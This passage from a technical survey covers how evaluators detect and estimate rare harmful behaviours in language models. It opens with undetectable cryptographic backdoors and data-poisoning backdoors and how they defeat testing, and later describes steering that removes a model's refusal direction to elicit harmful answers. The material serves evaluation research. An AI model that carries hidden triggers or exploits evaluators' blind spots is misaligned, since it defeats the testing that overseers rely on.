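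This means every query the evaluator can construct has the same distribution of answers whether or not the backdoor exists. Each query's expected information gain is effectively zero, and so is its value of information. Raising the loss from 1,000 units to a million doesn't raise that value, because no answer will change the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the backdoor exists.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that the trainer is malicious and keeps the key secret. It covers classifiers with two possible outputs, not language models, and it doesn't apply to dispositions that arise by accident in training.

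Access to the weights helps only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from inspection, so someone who examines the network might notice it, but still couldn't produce an input that sets it off. For two simple kinds of network, they also built backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect, under further assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are.

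An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule the model can learn only from the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the model can't either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

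This result assumes that the defender has the weights and a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. An evaluator who can only query the model can't find those triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make them very hard to find. In practice, examples come from red-teaming or incident investigations.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't require finding the trigger. The client could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure, with random numbers that the trainer didn't choose. This protects a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the trainer also designs the procedure. The client could also add random noise to each input and average the outputs, which disrupts a trigger made of small changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Further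 training doesn't reliably remove the network's response to the trigger, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary gradient-based training leaves unchanged.

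## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

The rule of three gives a ceiling on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared. An evaluator who needs the rate itself, for instance to weigh the harm of releasing a model against the cost of withholding it, has to see the behaviour many times. If the true rate is p and the evaluator collects n independent answers, the standard error of the measured rate, as a share of p, is

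√((1 − p) / (n · p)), or about 1/√(n · p) when p is small.

Estimating a rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 examples of the behaviour, and the expected number of examples in n answers is n · p. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means a million answers, which cost $10,000 at one cent each, or $2 million if each requires a two-dollar simulated task. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of answers needed at about 100 billion.

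### Rare answers and rare prompts

A behaviour can be rare because the target model seldom shows it in response to a given prompt, or because few prompts bring it out. The overall rate averages over prompts, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Testers often collect one answer per prompt, which tells them little about a prompt that seldom brings out the behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures the effect of repeated sampling on five small open models, using 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Part of the rise may come from the judge mislabelling harmless answers as harmful.

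### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the target's rate from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often. The evaluator draws answers from the proposal and weights each one by how likely the target was to write it, relative to the proposal. For one prompt x, the estimate is

rate = (1/k) · Σ_i [p(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x)] · h(y_i),

where k is the number of answers, p and q are the probabilities that the target and the proposal write answer y_i, and h is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

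Suppose the target gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal gives it half the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the evaluator draws 500 answers from the proposal, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimated rate will be about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 4.5% of the rate. If the evaluator had drawn the 500 answers from the target instead, they would probably have seen no harmful answers.

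A real model can word a harmful answer in many ways, and each wording has its own weight. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the target gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability 5% lower than the proposal does, the weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The best proposal therefore produces harmful answers often but otherwise keeps its token probabilities close to the target's.

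*Estimating Tail Risks* builds its sampling model by partly removing a direction associated with refusal from the target's activations. It keeps the sampling model close to the target by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the target take over after the first few tokens, from which point every probability ratio is 1. A program chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the requests. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but they look less like the target's own.

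With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and the reduction was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

The check is weakest at the lowest rates, where an evaluator most needs the method. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers, 10,000 directly sampled answers will contain one example on average, and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found none. Some reported rates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

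### Failures that the proposal misses

The proposal may rarely produce a kind of failure that the target produces, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. Suppose the target deletes a user's files in 6 of every 100,000 answers and overwrites them in 4, for a total failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the proposal deletes files in half of its answers but overwrites them in only one in a million.

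In 1,999 out of 2,000 investigations, a sample of 500 answers will contain no overwriting, and the estimate will be about 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. In the remaining investigation, one overwriting answer has a weight of 0.00004/0.000001 = 40 and raises the estimate to 8%, which is 800 times the true rate. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but an evaluator runs only one investigation.

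The usual diagnostics won't warn them. The standard error calculated from a typical sample is about 4% of the estimate, while the real standard error is 18 times the true rate. Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

variance = (rate² / k) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is how often the proposal shows the behaviour, and χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the target's. Here r is a comfortable 50%, but χ² is about 80,000, almost all of it from failures that the sample doesn't contain. Another common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which falls when a few weights dominate. With 250 equal weights it is 250, the best possible value.

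Their remedy, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal by adjusting the target's own parameters. In each round, the current proposal writes a batch of answers, and training increases

S − λ · R.

S is a score that rises as an answer gets closer to the behaviour, R is a penalty for token probabilities that differ from the target's, and λ sets the balance between them. If the failure is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command, S could reward the command alone, since the failure can't happen without it. Rewarding some harmless answers only wastes samples, because the judge later scores them as zero. Missing one version of the failure is worse because it causes under-coverage. The program raises λ when the observed weights become too uneven. After training, the evaluator draws fresh answers from the finished proposal. Unlike the steering method, this method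 needs no initial examples of the behaviour.

Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2 would use a given word, because they could calculate those rates accurately from token probabilities, even at one in a billion. For GPT-2 words with rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 answers typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the truth in 95% of runs. In one set of longer texts, getting within a factor of ten in 95% of runs took about 1,100 answers, compared with 92 million by direct sampling. Training took another 38,400 answers, but direct sampling still needed more than 800 times as much computing.

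The method is a poor choice for more common events. For texts containing three particular words in any order, which occurred 0.66% of the time, direct sampling was about 146 times as efficient. The method also reduces under-coverage but doesn't rule it out, since the penalty can't restore a kind of failure that S ignores. S is easy to write when the behaviour is using a single word, but much harder when it is deception.

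*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the target, without a proposal distribution, and periodically shifts sampling towards partly written answers whose activations suggest that the behaviour is coming. In methods of this type, if the program copies a partial answer ten times, each copy carries a tenth of the original's weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimated rate. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. It would probably help less with a failure that begins like any harmless answer.

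### From one prompt to a population

The methods so far hold the prompt fixed, but a small change of wording can greatly change how likely a behaviour is. *Estimating Tail Risks* used a language model to write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for the riskiest paraphrase it was 19%. This is an extreme case because it is the worst of 25, but the estimates for other requests also shifted by several orders of magnitude.

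To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the evaluator has to draw prompts from the reference distribution, estimate the rate for each, and average them. A few prompts can dominate that average. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces the behaviour in 10% of responses, and the rest produce it in one response in a million. The overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, and 99% of it comes from the rare prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them. The evaluator would then report a rate of one in a million, a hundred times too low, however precisely they had measured each prompt. Replaying real conversations supplies prompts from the right distribution, but the sample can still miss the rare ones.

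### Nested events

If a behaviour comes in degrees, the evaluator can approach the severe cases in stages. The probability of a severe case is a product of larger probabilities:

P(severe) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(severe | last level).

RareTrap, the method introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, uses this to estimate how often a prompt makes a model ramble. A severe case might be an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

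1. Send 1,000 random prompts and find the length that the longest 10% of answers reach, say 500 tokens.
2. Make small changes to those 100 prompts until there are 1,000 cases at this level. If a changed prompt's answer falls below 500 tokens, count the earlier version again.
3. Find the length that the longest 10% of these answers reach, say 1,200 tokens, and repeat. The next threshold might be 5,000.
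4. Stop when at least 10% of the answers reach 20,000 tokens. Suppose 20% do.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. It takes 3,700 queries, because each stage after the first reuses 100 cases. The same number of random prompts would produce fewer than one severe answer on average.

Making a small change to a prompt is not straightforward, so RareTrap creates each prompt from 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into 40 tokens from a small helper model's vocabulary. Changing the numbers slightly changes some of the tokens. The evaluator needs only the target's replies, so the researchers could also test commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort reached the 20,000-token limit on about 0.03% of prompts, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting did so on 1.3%. In nearly all of those GPT-5.4 answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit and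 the model returned no visible text.

These rates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary use. The choice of helper model also changes the distribution. Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself severely on 5.0% of prompts with one helper and 0.09% with another, and other estimates differed by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers say the results are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence" and offer them as a common measure for comparing models, though the comparisons are also rough. With one helper, Qwen3.8-27B and a recent Nemotron model had nearly the same rate of repetition, but with the other, Nemotron's rate was seven times Qwen's.

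In four setups, the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling, but nobody has checked the method at much lower rates. It also depends on milder cases leading to severe ones. If a trigger makes a model jump from 50 tokens to 20,000, refining the prompts that draw 500-token answers may never lead to that trigger. Behaviours such as deleting a database have no obvious milder stages.

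### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a few hundred queries and forecast what will happen with many more. For each query they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. They turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

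log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a · ψ + b.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. It means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability of the riskiest query is typically 10^−4 among 100 queries and 10^−3 among 1,000. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 10^−1.69, or about 2%.

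The fitted line also gives the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries, 1 − Π(1 − p_i). This can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a bad answer. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. In a second test, on multiple-choice questions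 about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

Most of these elicitation probabilities were stand-ins, such as the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Importance sampling can give better estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks* used its estimates for 30% of the paraphrased requests to closely predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But the split was random, so both groups probably contained paraphrases of the same requests, which made the prediction easier than it would be for unfamiliar requests.

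In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to estimate how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, which shallow measurements would not predict, and the forecasts can miss rare behaviours in the same way. If one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that always works, a sample of 1,000 queries will miss it 99% of the time, and the other queries give no evidence of it. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, which is far too little to cover the billions of queries a popular model receives.

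### Scoring the estimators

Ordinary measures of error can favour a bad estimator. Under relative squared error, (estimate/rate − 1)², an estimate ten times too high scores 81, while an estimate of zero scores only 1. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats a tenfold error the same in both directions but is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that avoids both problems:

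loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt,

where q is the true rate, p is the estimate, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite at p = 0. The evaluator sets α. At 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high cost about the same. At 2, the low one costs nearly five times as much.

One experiment compared ways of estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token. Importance sampling over inputs often found no example and returned zero. A nested-event method that searches the model's activations was the most accurate overall, while an older activation method tended to overestimate. With the penalty parameter α set to 1.5, the nested-event method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α set to 2, the older activation method scored best. The evaluator should therefore choose the penalty before the estimator,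 based on how a wrong rate would affect the decision.

The models had only one to four layers, and the reference rates were noisy. If a behaviour occurs once in a billion samples, the 4.3 billion samples used to estimate its reference rate contain about four examples, which gives a standard error of 48% of the rate. For a real target, the evaluator has no reference rate. They can still try the estimator on a more common behaviour of the same model and compare the result with direct sampling. This tests the software, but not whether the proposal covers the rare behaviour.

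### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the target | What it holds fixed | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Replies | Nothing | No examples appear, and the evaluator reads this as a rate of zero |
| Importance sampling | Activations or parameters, and token probabilities | The prompt | The proposal hardly ever produces one kind of failure |
| Weighted ensemble | Activations | The prompt | The early part of a failing answer looks harmless |
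| RareTrap | Replies, and a graded score for them | The decoding, on open models | Severe cases have no milder cases nearby |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Token probabilities, or many replies per query | The distribution of queries | The sample lacks a whole class of dangerous queries |

On open models, RareTrap always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has one answer and only the prompts vary. It ran commercial models at their default settings, which sample answers randomly, so those estimates depend on both the choice of prompts and the randomness in the answers.

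An outside evaluator who can only read replies is limited to direct sampling, RareTrap, and forecasting from repeated answers. Forecasting is expensive. In one trial, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, which is at least a million answers for each substance. They suggest dropping low-risk queries early to save money.

Estimation is even harder for agents. The importance sampling experiments used single replies, mostly from models that don't reason before answering. *Estimating Tail Risks* gives an untested formula for longer conversations, which multiplies the weights from every turn and needs a simulated user. If the target gave each token in a 10,000-token session a probability only 0.1% lower than the proposal did, the session's weight would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.
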